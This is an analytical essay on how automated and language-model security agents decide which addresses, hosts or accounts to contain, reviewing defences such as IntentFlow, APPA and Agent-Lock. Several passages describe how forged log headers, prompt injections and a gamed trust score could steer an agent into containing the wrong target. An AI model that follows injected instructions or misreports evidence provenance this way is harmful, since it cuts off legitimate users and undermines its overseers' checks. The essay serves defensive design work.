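An endorsement rule for containment needs to name the sensor as well as the field, because a field name alone doesn't show how the sensor obtained the value. On WEB-12, the peer address is better evidence than forwarded_for. On a server that only accepts traffic from the company's own proxy, the peer address is always the proxy's, and forwarded_for contains the visitor's address if the proxy replaces whatever the visitor wrote there.

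### A genuine value that nobody authorised

A value can also come from a reliable source and still be the wrong target. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes IntentFlow, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each argument that determines whom or what a call will reach. An argument v is safe only if

```
the user's request authorises v   AND   v comes from a permitted source
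```

A model first turns the request into a contract that lists what is authorised, such as the action, recipients and files. If the user asks for a message to "my manager", a directory converts those words into an address. The agent can't send the message to the legal team instead, even though the legal team's address comes from the same trusted directory.

In the main test, a check on sources alone let through 101 of 200 attacks, and IntentFlow let through 24. All 24 altered content, such as an email's subject, and none of the 134 attacks on recipients, files or other targets succeeded against it. IntentFlow also blocked all 50 attacks that used trusted but unauthorised values, while allowing 50 matching harmless tasks. A stricter check modelled on CaMeL blocked the same 50 attacks but also rejected 16 of the harmless tasks, because it required the exact value to appear in the request.

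These results depend on information that a working system would have to discover. The benchmark gave IntentFlow correct contracts and, in the main test, identified the documents that contained an attack. The researchers had also marked which arguments determine a target. When a program had to infer these arguments for other companies' tools, it missed about a quarter of them.

IntentFlow would also need a different kind of contract for containment, one that authorises a way of finding the target, such as taking the peer address of a connection that carried the attack. An analyst who writes "block whoever is attacking WEB-12" hasn't named an address, so IntentFlow in its stricter form would refuse 203.0.113.7.

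An address should not count as approved for blocking just because it appears in a request. IntentFlow lets an agent use a value from the user's request in almost any argument, even if the user mentioned it for another reason. An analyst might write, "The attack is reaching WEB-12 through 192.0.2.1, so find the source and block it." Under that rule, the agent could block 192.0.2.1, the gateway, because the analyst mentioned it.

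### What the agent can do after a refusal

Any rule strict enough to be useful will sometimes refuse the right target. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) ask in *APPA* how an agent can continue after such a refusal. They show that reading more data doesn't help when an action fails for lack of trust, because new data can only leave the agent's label unchanged or make it more restrictive.

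APPA instead gives the agent a list of permitted ways to proceed. The agent may complete a missing prerequisite, ask an authority to approve the action, or pass the data through a company-approved transformation. It can also read the untrusted data in a separate branch, whose conversation the main agent never sees.

An approval covers one exact call. Approval to block 203.0.113.7 for one hour can't be used to block it for two hours or to block another address. The address also keeps its untrusted label, so the agent can't reuse it elsewhere as if it were trusted. This avoids the problem Kolluri and colleagues described with endorsing a whole email. A person, a fixed rule or another model can give the approval, and the company limits what each may approve. A fixed rule would let the company approve routine blocks without waiting for an analyst.

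The separate branch is less useful for choosing a target. It can return only values of a fixed form, such as a number in a certain range or an item from a list, so it can't pass on an instruction. But Kravchenko and colleagues point out that the branch may still return a false value of the right form. If the company allowed the branch to return IP addresses, it could return 192.0.2.1 after reading record A.

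The researchers tested APPA on two sets of office and security tasks with three models. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed between 64 and 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the test. In the set of longer office tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 percent. It completed 35 percent without the list of ways forward and 56.5 percent without separate branches, and no attacks succeeded in either case. That is good evidence that recovery made the protected agent much more useful. However, none of the 20 scenarios in this set was about containment, and the researchers reused them for every repetition.

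If the attack came from a compromised office laptop behind the gateway, recovery would matter to the company because a sensible rule would not allow the agent to block 192.0.2.1. The company could approve a transformation that uses the gateway's own log to find which computer opened the connection. The agent would then have the laptop's device ID and could ask to isolate the laptop instead of cutting off the office.

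### Three written rules

The gate in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) refuses by default. The listed reasons for refusal include an unknown source, an expired permission, a permission that no longer matches the action, and an exceeded budget. The company could write its endorsement rules the same way, so that automation refuses anything they do not cover. The time limits below are only examples.

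| | Block an address | Isolate a host | Disable an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Peer address, never forwarded_for | Device ID, never a host name or other text in the alert | Internal account ID from a successful login, never from a failed one |
| Sensor | The web server on WEB-12, which visitors reach directly | The endpoint service, after it has checked the agent's secret key | The identity provider |
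| Conditions | The TCP handshake finished, and the same connection carried a request that matched an attack rule. The address doesn't belong to the company, a partner or a known shared network. | Code has fetched this device's own records and found the malicious program there. The device is not on the protected list. | A second source links the login to the attack. The account belongs to a person and not to a program. |
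| Permitted use | Block this one address from reaching WEB-12, at the outer firewall | Isolate this one device and keep the security team's connection to it open | End this account's sessions and refuse new logins |
| Expiry | The permission lapses after 5 minutes if unused. The block ends after 1 hour. | The permission lapses after 5 minutes if unused. An analyst reviews the isolation within 4 hours. | The permission lapses after 5 minutes if unused. An analyst reviews the account within 1 hour. |

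The first rule lets the company use record A to block 203.0.113.7. The forged header has no effect because the rule doesn't use it, and the ownership check would reject the gateway's address anyway. That check depends on the company's records being accurate. Addington has a similar check, which compares each proposed action with records of the organisation's machines, accounts and approved changes.

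Given Record B, the company would not disable svc-backup, both because the logins failed and because a program uses the account. It could still write a version of the address rule for the login service and block 203.0.113.7 there. If an intruder did take over svc-backup, an analyst would decide whether to disable it, under the third rule. Given Record C, the company could isolate WEB-12 unless the server is on the protected list, and the name of the malicious program would not affect the choice of target.

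A block and an isolation should expire differently. When the block on 203.0.113.7 ends, the company should require a new completed connection before renewing it. During the block, the firewall receives only connection requests, which anyone can forge. If those requests extended the block, an outsider could keep a blocked customer out indefinitely. An isolated machine may still have the intruder's program on it, and reconnecting it automatically would undo the containment, so the company should call in an analyst when the time limit runs out.

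These rules can still cause harm when every value is accurate. An attacker might connect through a commercial VPN address that many customers share. If the company doesn't know the address is shared, the first rule will block those customers too. An attacker who has stolen the finance director's password could use it conspicuously on the last day of the month, so that the company disables the account just when the director needs it.

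## When does a second source count as corroboration?

The company's rule for disabling an account requires a second source that links the login to the attack. That source counts as corroboration only if the attacker who wrote the first record could not also have written the second. Counting products is a poor test because several products may raise alerts from one log. If the company's firewall, log-search system and language-model agent all read the forwarded_for value in record A, all three will report 192.0.2.1 from a single header that the attacker wrote.

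*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) covers agents that base an action on several sources. It gives all the sources that one party controls a single vote, however many records they supply. If an attacker controls at most k parties, then k + 1 votes must include at least one honest one. Without this rule, an attacker who has corrupted one source can meet the quota by sending enough records from it.

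*Witnessd* (2026), a design for proving how a piece of digital work was made, gives a stricter test of whether two sources are separate. No single party may control both, no shared secret may open both, and no common flaw may affect both. Breaking into one must not help an attacker break into the other. Two products from different vendors fail this test if the same administrator password opens both.

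### Counting the footholds

To apply this to a containment rule, the company can list, for each record the rule requires, every position from which an attacker could produce that record. It then looks for the smallest set of positions that includes at least one from every list. If Pᵢ is the list for record i, the number of footholds the attacker needs is

```
k = min |S|   such that   S ∩ Pᵢ ≠ ∅ for every record i
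```

*Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) applies similar reasoning to attestation, in which a computer sends evidence about the software it is running. Sending copies of the evidence along separate paths can force an attacker to corrupt more components, and the attacker will look for a way to corrupt as few as possible.

Suppose the attacker controls WEB-12 but doesn't have the password for svc-backup, and wants the company to disable the account so that the backups stop. The nightly backup starts on the storage server, so svc-backup doesn't need to log in from WEB-12. The company's playbook disables the account if three products suggest that an intruder on WEB-12 is using it.

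| Source | Record the playbook accepts | Positions from which an attacker without the password could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal firewall | A connection from WEB-12 to the storage server | WEB-12, the firewall |
| Identity provider | 50 failed logins to svc-backup from WEB-12 | WEB-12, the identity provider |
| Endpoint agent on WEB-12 | A program running as svc-backup | WEB-12, the endpoint service |

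WEB-12 is on every list, so k is 1. The attacker can open the connection, type the account name fifty times and, with administrator rights, tamper with the agent's report. The company can get better corroboration by asking for different records from the same products.

| Source | Record the playbook accepts | Positions from which an attacker without the password could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal firewall | A connection from WEB-12 to the storage server | WEB-12, the firewall |
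| Identity provider | A successful login to svc-backup from WEB-12 | The identity provider |
| Endpoint agent on the storage server | A session that svc-backup opened from WEB-12 | The storage server, the endpoint service, the identity provider |

The identity provider is on the last list because whoever controls it could let the attacker in without the password. The smallest set is now WEB-12 and the identity provider, so k is 2, even though three products have to agree. The attacker already has WEB-12 and needs only the identity provider, but someone who controlled that could disable svc-backup directly and wouldn't need to trick the playbook.

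A shared component can undo this improvement. If all three products send their records to one log store and the playbook reads them there, the log store joins every list and k falls back to 1. Signing the records would help, because the signed ledger in *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) reveals whether anyone has altered, removed or reordered records on the way. It can't detect a false record from a compromised machine that signs its own reports, so it would remove the log store from the lists but leave WEB-12 on the first one.

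A language model can also be a shared component. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity* has the model read each source separately, so that one tampered document can't supply the evidence for two sources. But a systematic mistake in the model's reading would still affect every vote, because the same model reads every source. A second agent doesn't add a source if it only reads the first agent's messages. Al-Eryani (2026) shows in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that a monitor limited to such messages can't tolerate even one compromised channel.

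The company should make these lists for each field its rule uses, since one record can mix fields from the client and the provider, as Manivannan and Alharthi found in cloud logs. It should also consider how hard each position is to reach. A higher k doesn't always make the rule safer, because two poorly protected laptops may be easier to take over than one firewall.

### What is agreement worth?

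Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm in 1 percent of the cases where nothing is wrong. If their errors are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely, both raise a false alarm in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of those cases, or 1 in 10,000. This calculation fails if an attacker writes both records, because the attacker can make them agree every time.

A likelihood ratio measures how much the two alarms should change the company's estimate:

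```
LR = P(both alarms | claim true) / P(both alarms | claim false)

odds after the alarms = odds before × LR
```

Suppose the claim is that an intruder is using svc-backup, and the odds before the alarms are 1 to 1,000. Each of the two sensors detects 90 percent of real cases, independently of the other. Let s be the share of false cases in which an attacker stages the evidence. If the attacker can write both records, the probability of both alarms when the claim is false is s + (1 − s) × 0.0001, where 0.0001 is the probability that both fire without staging. This is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

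| How the false alarms arise | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no staging | 8,100 | 89% |
| The attacker writes one record in 1% of false cases, and the other sensor stays independent | about 4,070 | 80% |
| The attacker writes both records in 1% of false cases | about 80 | 7% |
| The attacker writes both records in every false case | 0.81 | 0.08% |

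If the attacker can write both records, staging one false case in a hundred reduces the probability from 89 percent to 7 percent. More sensors of the same kind would hardly help, because the ratio cannot exceed 1/s, which here is 100. If the attacker can write only one record, the probability is still 80 percent. In the last row, the ratio is below 1, so the agreement is not evidence for the claim.

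The company can measure a sensor's ordinary error rate, but it can't measure s in the same way, because an attacker who learns the rule can stage more alarms. Al-Eryani makes the same distinction for the monitors that supervise automatic control of mobile networks. An engineer can calculate a limit on the risk from random error using its rate, but can't do this for an attacker's interference because it has no such rate.

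### Checks that produce new evidence

The company can run a live check instead of looking for another stored record. To fake the result, the attacker would have to control the answer at that moment. The TCP handshake is one such check, because someone who has only forged an address can't complete it.

The company's software can also query a machine or service directly. Before acting against svc-backup, it could check with the identity provider whether the account has an open session and where that session came from. This would supply the trusted record that the models in Barnes's tests often failed to fetch before acting. The query should include a random number, and the service should include that number in its signed response. Otherwise an attacker on the network could replay an old response.

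A second source can corroborate the first only if the attacker doesn't control it. An intruder with administrator rights on WEB-12 may be able to make its endpoint agent report that all is well. The company would learn more by checking the storage server for connections from WEB-12.

Two machines that communicate can each keep a record of the connection. If someone claims that the gateway attacked WEB-12, the company can check the gateway's log for a matching outgoing connection. The forged header in record A would fail this check, as would the complaints against the Tor relays, because the relays never sent the packets. The two records need to agree on the time, addresses and port numbers. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity* similarly ties each piece of evidence to one transaction, so that an attacker can't combine a genuine record of one event with a record of another.

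Keeping records at both ends also makes them harder to erase. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging system for smart devices in which a device that interacts with another keeps a receipt. The receipt stays valid even if someone deletes all the other device's logs.

None of these checks shows why an event happened. An intruder on WEB-12 can open a real connection to a healthy database server, and both machines will record it correctly. Al-Eryani describes the same problem with phones that deliberately create poor radio conditions and then report them accurately. Authentication doesn't catch this because nothing is forged. The matching records are good evidence that WEB-12 contacted the database server, but they don't show that the server is infected.

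### How a forged key got a certificate revoked

Some evidence can be checked without trusting whoever supplied it. A website's certificate contains a public key, and the site's owner keeps the matching private key secret because anyone who has it can impersonate the site. If someone reports that a private key has leaked, the company that issued the certificate can ask the reporter for a signature made with that key. A valid signature proves that the key is exposed, even if the reporter is a criminal.

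In 2017, Symantec revoked a certificate without making such a check. The rules required issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its private key was compromised. In *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*, Böck (2017) describes testing whether issuers checked reported keys. He registered two domains anonymously and ordered free test certificates from Symantec and Comodo, then the two largest issuers.

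The certificates used RSA, in which the public key consists of two numbers, a modulus N and an exponent e. A private key file repeats those numbers and adds secret ones, including two primes, p and q, whose product is N. Böck made files that combined the public numbers from his certificates with secret numbers from an unrelated key. He posted them on Pastebin, a public site for sharing text, and reported them along with several private keys that really had leaked.

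Comodo replied that something was wrong with the key, while Symantec revoked the certificate. This affected only Böck's own test domain, but he could have built the same kind of file for someone else's website, because every certificate contains the public numbers.

Comparing the public numbers in the file with those in the certificate is not enough, because they will match if the attacker has simply copied them. It is like treating two copies of one log line as independent records. Böck gives two checks that would have caught the forgery. One is to multiply p and q and see whether the result is N. With unrealistically small numbers, the forged file might look like this:

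```
certificate:   N = 3233
forged file:   N = 3233, p = 47, q = 71

47 × 71 = 3337, so the secret numbers do not belong to this certificate
```

After this consistency check, the issuer still has to compare the key's public numbers with those in the certificate. The other check is to sign a new random message with the reported private key and verify the signature with the certificate's public key. Böck's forged key couldn't have produced a valid signature.

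The mistake was easy to make because most of the instructions Böck found online compared only the public parts, as did a function for checking private keys in the widely used OpenSSL library. Lifehacker Australia quotes Symantec admitting that its key-matching process had a gap, which the company said it had corrected.

Böck reported under his real name that the key was faulty. Symantec's customer service still told him, when he wrote as the domain's owner, that the key was compromised. An owner who doesn't know what evidence led to the revocation can't easily challenge it.

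In the comments on Böck's post, a reader suggested having the leaked key sign the revocation request. Böck replied that ACME, a protocol for managing certificates automatically, already supported this, although he thought only one issuer, Let's Encrypt, offered it. The company could treat leaked access keys for its cloud services similarly. If someone reports one, the company can test whether the key works and then revoke it, without trusting the reporter. The company can't do the same for 203.0.113.7, because nothing about an IP address proves that its user is malicious.

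### Is one trustworthy sensor enough?

Some recent designs assume that the attacker can't interfere with every source. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes C-MADF, which can isolate hosts and block network traffic. The system requires certain investigative steps before a disruptive action. One trained policy favours stopping threats and another favours caution, and if they disagree strongly, the system can send the case to a person.

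C-MADF's threat model lets the attacker drop, delay, replay or insert some of the telemetry, but at least one trustworthy path must remain observable. On a public dataset of device traffic, C-MADF had a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 percent for three earlier systems. Its guarantees apply only to this limited attacker, so the results give no reason to expect the same protection if the attacker controls every path.

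The assumption that at least one evidence path is trustworthy is a reasonable minimum, since no defence can learn the truth if the attacker writes all its evidence. But the defence may not know which path to trust, and that path may not show anything useful. An untampered record of WEB-12's processor load, for example, wouldn't reveal who is using svc-backup. The two policies don't count as separate sources, because both base their decisions on the same view of the network.

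Al-Eryani models an attacker who controls q measurement channels, without measurement noise and without the defender knowing which channels are compromised. The paper proves that a monitor can be reliable only if the channels would still settle the question after any 2q of them were removed. If every channel answers the same question directly, the defender needs at least 2q + 1 channels, so two sensors aren't enough when the attacker controls one. If one sensor raises an alarm about svc-backup and the other doesn't, an intruder may have taken over the account and suppressed the second alarm, or the account may be safe and the intruder may have forged the first. A better detector couldn't tell which, because it would receive identical records in both cases.

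Knowing in advance which sensors an attacker can't influence helps a great deal. In Al-Eryani's example network, three such counters raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. At that point, the trusted counters alone were enough to determine the answer. The calculation covers one small mobile network, and a company would need its own figures. Still, it suggests that a few well-protected sensors in the right places may be more useful than many ordinary ones.

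*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machinery maintenance, makes a similar assumption. Its analysis covers an attack on either the text the agent retrieves or the sensor readings, but not on both at once. In the company's case, a single intruder on WEB-12 could both write text into the web log and alter the endpoint agent's reports.

If the records fit two explanations, the company can look for an action that makes sense under both. For example, an intruder on WEB-12 may have stolen the password for svc-backup or may only want it to look that way. In either case, the company can refuse logins to svc-backup from WEB-12 while leaving the account active for the storage server, so the backups continue.

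### How much time can the company spend checking?

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest case of 27 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports that the security firm ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes among its customers and a fastest case of four minutes. Both firms sell faster responses and so have a reason to report short times, but their averages are close.

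Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says that the median time for one group of attackers to hand its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations. In one of them, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, so the company may have much longer than 22 seconds to act.

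AI agents can do more than people in the same amount of time. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's estimate that a person issues dozens of commands an hour, while an AI agent issues about 1,500. The table uses that rate. Its times for the query and the analyst are illustrative, and the other two times are ReliaQuest's averages.

| Delay | Share of a 29-minute breakout | Commands an AI attacker could issue |
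|---|---|---|
| Automatic query, 5 seconds | 0.3% | about 2 |
| Automated containment, 4 minutes | 14% | 100 |
| Analyst's review, 15 minutes | 52% | 375 |
| Manual containment, 16 hours | 33 times as long | 24,000 |

An automatic check adds little delay in an average case, though a five-second check would take almost a fifth of the fastest breakout time. Waiting for a person takes much longer. In September 2026, an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run largely by volunteers, and gained full control of its ticketing system "in seconds", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain the intruder. Its volunteers had to assemble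 in person, so a company with a permanent security team should be faster.

Detection also takes some of the available time. A company that took 19 minutes to notice an average criminal intruder would have about 10 minutes left before the intruder reached another machine. That is enough time for many automatic queries, but perhaps not for an analyst who has to be woken first.

Whether to wait depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the target is right, W the cost of containing the wrong one, and D the extra damage a real intruder would do during the check. If the check catches every wrong target, waiting is worthwhile when

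```
(1 − p) × W > p × D
```

With the 7 percent probability from the earlier example, the company should check unless the delay would do more than about 12 times as much harm as a wrongful containment. At 80 percent, it should check only if a wrongful containment would do more than four times as much harm as the delay. Disabling svc-backup by mistake could easily do that much harm, but blocking one outside address for an hour might not.

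### Silencing the second source

If a rule requires corroboration, an intruder has a reason to suppress the second source. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of attacks on and by language-model agents, notes that attackers can block or jam what an agent can retrieve or verify. The attacker on WEB-12 might stop the endpoint agent or flood the log store. Delaying the second record may be enough. For example, if the company's permission to act lapses after five minutes, the attacker only has to delay the record by six minutes.

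Stricter rules are harder to trigger falsely but easier to obstruct. With three sources that share no weak position, the numbers are:

| Evidence required | Sources the attacker must forge to cause a wrongful containment | Sources the attacker must silence to prevent a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of the three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

When a company can obtain three separate sources, accepting any two is a sensible compromise. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), a set of 370 test cases based on 56 reconstructed attacks, 70.1 percent of the attacker's actions that the full logs could establish needed at least two records. For 63.4 percent, more than one set of records was sufficient, so investigators often have some choice of evidence. The benchmark measures whether the records are enough to show what happened, not how often the alternatives come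 from sources that one attacker couldn't control. Some companies also have gaps in their monitoring before any attack begins. ReliaQuest lists poor logging and devices without endpoint agents among the most common failures it found.

The company should distinguish a source that answers "no" from one that doesn't answer. Numbered records and regular check-in messages can reveal that records are missing, including in the attack that *Accountability of Things* considers, where someone withholds the latest records and everything after them so that the log seems to have ended normally.

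If an endpoint agent's silence counted as proof of an intrusion, an attacker could get a healthy server isolated by jamming its agent. When an agent goes silent, the company could instead alert an analyst and query the machines that the server normally talks to. If data from those machines confirms that the intruder is on WEB-12, the server's silent agent may be unable to carry out an isolation order, in which case the company would have to disconnect the server at the network switch.

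## Which targets should automation be barred from, or limited to?

Even if three separate sources agree that an intruder is using the svc-backup account, disabling it stops the backups. The company may therefore want a person to decide whether to contain some targets, however good the evidence is. It can write a protected list, which names the targets that automation may not contain without a person's approval, or a target allowlist, which names the only targets that automation may contain.

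The two lists differ most on targets that nobody thought of. Suppose the company's inventory covers only 4,000 of its 4,096 machines. With a protected list, automation may isolate any of the other 96, including an old computer that runs the door locks. With an allowlist, automation leaves all 96 alone, and an intruder on one of them can continue until an analyst steps in.

| Target | With a protected list | With a target allowlist |
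|---|---|---|
| A finance laptop in the inventory | Automation may isolate it | Automation may isolate it, if the laptop is on the list |
| The gateway, 192.0.2.1 | A person decides | A person decides |
| One of the 96 unrecorded machines | Automation may isolate it | A person decides |
| An outside address that the company has never seen | Automation may block it | A person decides |

An allowlist is impractical for outside addresses, because the company can't list its attackers in advance. It could use an allowlist for its own machines and accounts, and a protected list for the outside addresses it depends on, such as those of partners and software update servers.

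Designers disagree about whether to contain unknown machines inside the network. AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, explains that Microsoft's product contains the IP addresses of unmanaged devices because they are unmonitored and easy for attackers to exploit. Addington's system does the opposite and treats an unknown machine as critical. Either choice can be wrong, since the machine may be an intruder's laptop or an unregistered laboratory instrument. Microsoft's approach does less damage than full isolation would, because only managed devices block the address and the unknown machine can still reach everything else.

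### Finding out what an identifier refers to

A list of machines is useful only if the company can tell which machine an alert is about. If the alert gives an internal address, the company has to convert it to an inventory record before checking the list:

```
alert:            10.0.4.17 attacked WEB-12 at 09:14
address log:      device D-2208 had 10.0.4.17 from 08:50 to 09:30
inventory:        D-2208 is a finance laptop that automation may isolate
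```

If automation acts at 09:40, another device may have that address. The company should look up which device had the address at 09:14 and then isolate D-2208 by its device ID. *Microsoft Defender XDR automatic attack disruption* (Partyka, 2024) describes containment that follows a device when its IP address changes, so the next device to use the old address isn't blocked.

The check also has to cover every way of writing a target. Cid's word for "every address" got past the never-block lists of three programs. A block on the range 192.0.2.0/24 would have a similar effect, because it includes the gateway without naming it. Host names are also a poor basis for protection. Addington considers an attacker who names a malicious machine backup-server-01. A company that protected every host whose name began with "backup" would protect that machine.

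Some identifiers refer to more than one machine. A whole office shares the gateway's address, and the company has no access to a list of the customers who share a commercial VPN address.

Content-delivery networks cause a similar problem. They keep copies of organisations' websites on servers around the world, and one address may serve many unrelated sites. If an intruder's program contacts a site on such a network, blocking the address can cut the defending company's staff off from all the other sites it serves, and the malicious site may reappear at another address. The company could put the network's published address ranges on its protected list and block the malicious domain by name, but then automation won't block the address of an attacker who uses the same network.

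### How Agent-Lock decides

Addington's system, Agent-Lock, is a prototype that puts a rule-checking program between a language-model agent and its tools. Addington presented it at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The program ignores the agent's reasoning and compares the proposed action with seven registries:

| Registry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assets | Each machine's owner and importance, from Tier 0 (critical) to Tier 3 |
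| Identities | Which accounts belong to administrators, senior people or programs |
| Time | Business hours, maintenance windows and periods when nobody may make changes |
| Changes | Approved changes, who approved them and what they allow |
| Budgets | How many disruptive actions automation may take in a given time |
| Topology | The connections that monitoring and logins depend on |
| Provenance | A trust score for each source and field of evidence |

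Before the agent reads a log entry, Agent-Lock removes text that looks like an instruction. After the agent fills in its short form, fixed rules allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. Further rules cover sequences of actions, including limits on their number and checks that the monitoring systems stay reachable. The checks added 54 milliseconds on average, compared with two to five seconds for the model's reasoning.

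If a host is missing from the asset registry, Agent-Lock treats it as Tier 0, so automation can isolate only hosts that the registry lists at a lower tier. This sensibly protects a forgotten server, but it also protects a new machine plugged in by an intruder. The Tier 0 rule blocks the action outright. In Addington's published procedure, Agent-Lock then logs the decision and returns an error to the agent, but doesn't page anyone. The company should change that, because an analyst needs to see an attack from an unknown machine.

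### What the theorem depends on

Addington gives a proof sketch that Agent-Lock will not disrupt a Tier 0 asset, based on one rule:

```
the action is disruptive  AND  the target is Tier 0   ⇒   block
```

The theorem assumes three things. The asset registry gives the right tier for every Tier 0 asset, with unknown assets counted as Tier 0. The tools do what the action describes and have no side effects the system hasn't modelled. The attacker can manipulate at most one log record per decision and can't directly change Agent-Lock's code or the registry.

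The proof is short because the rule doesn't use the logs. A forged record may lead the model to propose isolating a domain controller, but the registry still lists the controller as Tier 0, so the rule blocks the action. This holds for any number of forged records, so the limit of one isn't needed for this rule. The registry must be correct, however, because if someone has recorded the gateway as Tier 2, the theorem no longer applies to it.

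The assumption about side effects is also hard to meet, because a firewall rule can make a Tier 0 server unreachable even when it names a different address. The theorem doesn't protect ordinary machines, so without another rule, an attacker could get thousands of laptops isolated one by one.

The Tier 0 rule in the paper's sample code covers only shutting down and isolating hosts, while the theorem's examples of disruptive actions also include revoking users and changing access rules. Neither mentions blocking an IP address, which is how the attacker in record A cuts off the office.

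The sample code has a separate rule for blocking an address, which checks the trust score of the evidence. But the rule reads the name of the evidence's source from the form the model filled in. A model under the attacker's influence could take 192.0.2.1 from the forwarded_for header and write that the evidence came from a trusted endpoint sensor. The form also has a field for the log entry's ID, so the code could look up the true source in that entry. The prototype may do this, but the published sample doesn't.

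An attacker might also raise a field's trust score honestly. Agent-Lock updates the score after seeing how an action turned out:

```
new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome

outcome = 1 if good, 0 if bad
```

Addington proves that bad outcomes can only reduce the set of permitted actions, but good ones can enlarge it. Suppose η is 0.1, the forwarded_for field starts with a score of 0.5 and a block requires 0.8. Nine good outcomes in a row would raise the score to about 0.81. An attacker could send requests with accurate headers from disposable addresses, let the system use those headers for low-risk actions that don't need a high score, and then send a request with a forged header.

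### The 50-case test

Addington built test cases by combining network traffic from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of attacks on connected devices, with invented security records. Twenty cases had clear signs of malware, 15 had unusual but harmless activity, ten had prompt injections and five had forged logs that implicated the organisation's own machines. Addington ran each case five times with GPT-4 under three arrangements.

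| Result | Agent alone | Agent with a check on the form's layout | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action on harmless activity | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action after an injection or forged log | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock reduced correct responses by four percentage points and eliminated every harmful action in the test. In a further comparison, eight of the ten injections succeeded with the provenance check off and none with it on. This suggests that the provenance check provided most of the protection against injections, and that a well-formed request offers little protection by itself.

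The last two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Eight successes would be more than half of the 15 injection and forgery cases, even if all five forged logs had failed. Yet the agent with no protection went wrong in only 22 percent of those cases, so removing one check from Agent-Lock seems to have left the agent worse off than having no checks. The percentages may instead be shares of all 50 cases. Then 22 percent would be 11 cases, enough for eight injections and three forged logs. Nothing in the paper confirms this, and it defines the rate as a percentage of the harmless and adversarial cases. Alternatively, the two tests may have counted success differently.

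The test is also small. It produced no harmful actions in 15 adversarial cases, but the true rate of harmful actions could still be almost one in five, even if the cases were a fair sample of real attacks. Only five cases involved forged evidence against the organisation's own machines, and Addington wrote both the cases and the rules. The test covered the checks on single actions but not the rules about sequences. Addington acknowledges that it included no reconstructed real incidents and proposes testing the design with outdated registries. The results are a reason to try this design, but they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied the registries.

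### From exempting critical machines to containing them narrowly

Microsoft said in early 2023 that its automatic attack disruption tracks "network-critical assets" and refrains from containing them, so that automation doesn't harm the network (Help Net Security, *Microsoft announces automatic BEC, ransomware attack disruption capabilities*, 2023).

That policy left the most valuable machines without automatic containment. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78 percent of human-operated attacks. In more than 35 percent, a domain controller was the main machine spreading the ransomware.

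In April 2025, Microsoft announced a compromise that blocks only the traffic the attack uses. According to AvivSharon, the product decides what to restrict by looking up the machine's role, so a domain controller can keep checking logins. This is a less stark choice than a list that either allows or bars automated action on each machine. But if the attacker uses the same function as everyone else, the product must either leave some of the attack running or interrupt ordinary work.

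Microsoft also interprets alerts differently on critical machines, many of which it identifies automatically. DorFenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, argues that these machines have less routine activity, so a weak signal on one means more. According to the post, this approach stopped attacks several days earlier in 40 percent of the incidents in which it triggered, and in another 40 percent it turned weak signals into grounds for action. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the post doesn't give the number of incidents. If the product needs less evidence to act on a domain controller, an attacker may also need to forge less, though the narrower response limits what the forgery can achieve.

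Microsoft uses something closer to an allowlist for full isolation. It says its automatic device isolation, introduced in 2026, currently applies only to workstations that run its endpoint agent. WEB-12 is a server, so this feature wouldn't take the public website offline. At QNET, a direct-selling company, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. The product selected isolation 102 seconds later and had cut the machine off after 128 seconds.

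Customers can also keep some connections open during isolation. *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* (amibarayev, 2025) describes exceptions for particular processes and IP addresses. The company might use an exception to keep a management tool connected, although an intruder on the machine could try to use the same connection.

Microsoft's exclusions can be hard to use well because they may cover too much or too little. Microsoft cautions that excluding a device group also switches off other automated investigation and repair for that group. For accounts, Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* warns that an exclusion doesn't apply to responses triggered by custom detections, which are rules the customer writes. So svc-backup could be on the exclusion list and still lose access because of one of the customer's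 own rules. A protected list should be checked at the last step before the tool acts, where every request has to pass through it.

### Accounts for emergencies

Many organisations keep one or two emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, that have full administrative rights but that nobody normally uses. If automation disables the regular administrator accounts, someone can log in with an emergency account and undo the damage. The emergency account has to be on the protected list, or an attacker who knows its name could get it disabled by entering 50 wrong passwords, as in record B.

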